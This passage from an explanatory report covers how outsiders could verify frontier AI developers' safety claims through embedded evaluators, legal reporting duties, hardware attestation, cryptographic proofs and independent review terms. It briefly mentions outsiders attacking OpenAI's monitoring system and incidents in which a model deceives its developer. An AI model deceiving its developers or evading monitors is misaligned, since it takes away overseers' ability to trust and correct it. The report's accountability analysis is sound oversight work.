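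- The third tier, which only METR is known to have, adds employee-like access.

In early November it was still unclear what the arrangement could achieve. METR's October review was done by people engaged before the announcement, and McCandlish described the November work as separate from the embedded evaluators. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, but in mid-October Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were still at an early stage.

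OpenAI's progress is harder to judge. It gave outsiders three weeks to attack its monitoring system, which is substantial access for one task, but it had promised them a continuing presence. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the terms for embedded evaluators were still being negotiated.

### Evidence that the law requires

Embedded evaluators depend on a company's consent. Laws can require unwilling companies to provide evidence, though much of it goes to officials rather than the public.

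| Source of the duty | What developers must provide | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The public |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models, and reports of critical incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | A detailed safety report on each of the most capable models, and reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |
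| EU AI Act | Answers to the Commission's requests for information | The Commission |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | The public for the framework, the state for incidents |

California's public reports are statements by the company, but the law forbids materially false or misleading ones, so the reports are somewhat stronger evidence than a blog post. The confidential summaries are more unusual because they cover models that a company uses internally and may never release.

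The law defines critical incidents narrowly, mainly as events that cause death or injury, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Most of the failures that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 would probably not qualify, so a company that files no incident reports may still have had failures.

The EU reports contain more detail, and the Code generally calls for independent outside evaluators to help assess the most capable models. But signatories have to publish only a summary, and only if it helps assess or reduce serious risks. A regulator could therefore know that a company's safeguards are weak when customers and researchers don't.

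The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act in August 2026 and sent information requests that month. A company that gives false answers risks a fine, so the answers should be more reliable than replies to a voluntary survey. The Commission can also request information from companies that have refused to sign the Code. But outsiders may learn only that the Commission sent a request, not what the company answered.

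Illinois will go further by requiring audits from 2028. An audit could establish whether a company follows its own framework, which the reports companies write about themselves cannot do. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, who chooses them and how much of their findings the company has to publish.

### Technical proof that a process ran

Hardware and cryptography could let outsiders check some practices without trusting the company's staff or reading its secrets.

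With *hardware attestation*, a chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. An outsider who knows the fingerprint of an approved filter can confirm that a particular server is running that filter. Processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia support forms of attestation, and some commercial cloud services use it.

The method covers only the machines that take part, so a company could run an unfiltered copy of its model on other machines. Researchers have also extracted secret keys from such hardware by physically tampering with it. This is a particular problem here because the company under review may own the building where the chips are kept.

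A *cryptographic proof* can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. The proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip, but producing it takes far more computing power than running the model. Researchers have built these proofs for models much smaller than today's leading systems, but the method isn't yet practical for everyday use with the largest models.

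How a model was trained is harder to prove, but a developer could save the model's state at regular intervals and let an auditor repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training. If 1% of the stretches didn't match the developer's account, an auditor who checked 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch.

Repeating even a small part of a very large training run is expensive, and small numerical differences between chips can make the results differ slightly even if the developer reported the original run accurately. No leading developer is known to have opened a full training run to this kind of check.

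These methods would suit some practices better than others. A developer could prove that its reward software received only final answers, not the chain of thought, which Anthropic and OpenAI both got wrong. But proof that a filter ran doesn't show that it works, and the methods can't show whether a safety committee took an objection seriously.

### Who pays, selects and publishes

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but its partnership with Accenture fits this standard poorly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture and that Anthropic acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture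 also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when they trust the technology.

METR is in a stronger position. OpenAI reported no financial ties to it in the FLI survey, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it still depends on developers for access.

The companies also choose their reviewers, which would matter even if every reviewer were honest. Suppose a reviewer approves a good practice 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. A good practice is then three times as likely as a bad one to get a favourable review. If a company privately commissions three independent reviews and publishes only the best, a good practice gets at least one approval 99.9% of the time and a bad one 66%. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5.

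A veto does less damage if the public knows that a review is under way. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews in March and May 2026, but it let METR say publicly that it was working on them, so people would have noticed if a review never appeared. The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had weaker terms. The participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could each have left silently before approving the use of their private information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

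Control over publication was still in dispute after the September pledges. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control as late as 5 October. The sources said Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

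Under the terms announced a week later, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was removed. This is a large improvement on the earlier veto, though METR's November report shows how much a company can remove with redaction rights alone.

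The companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. It would also make it harder to compare from the inside how two developers apply the same safety practice.
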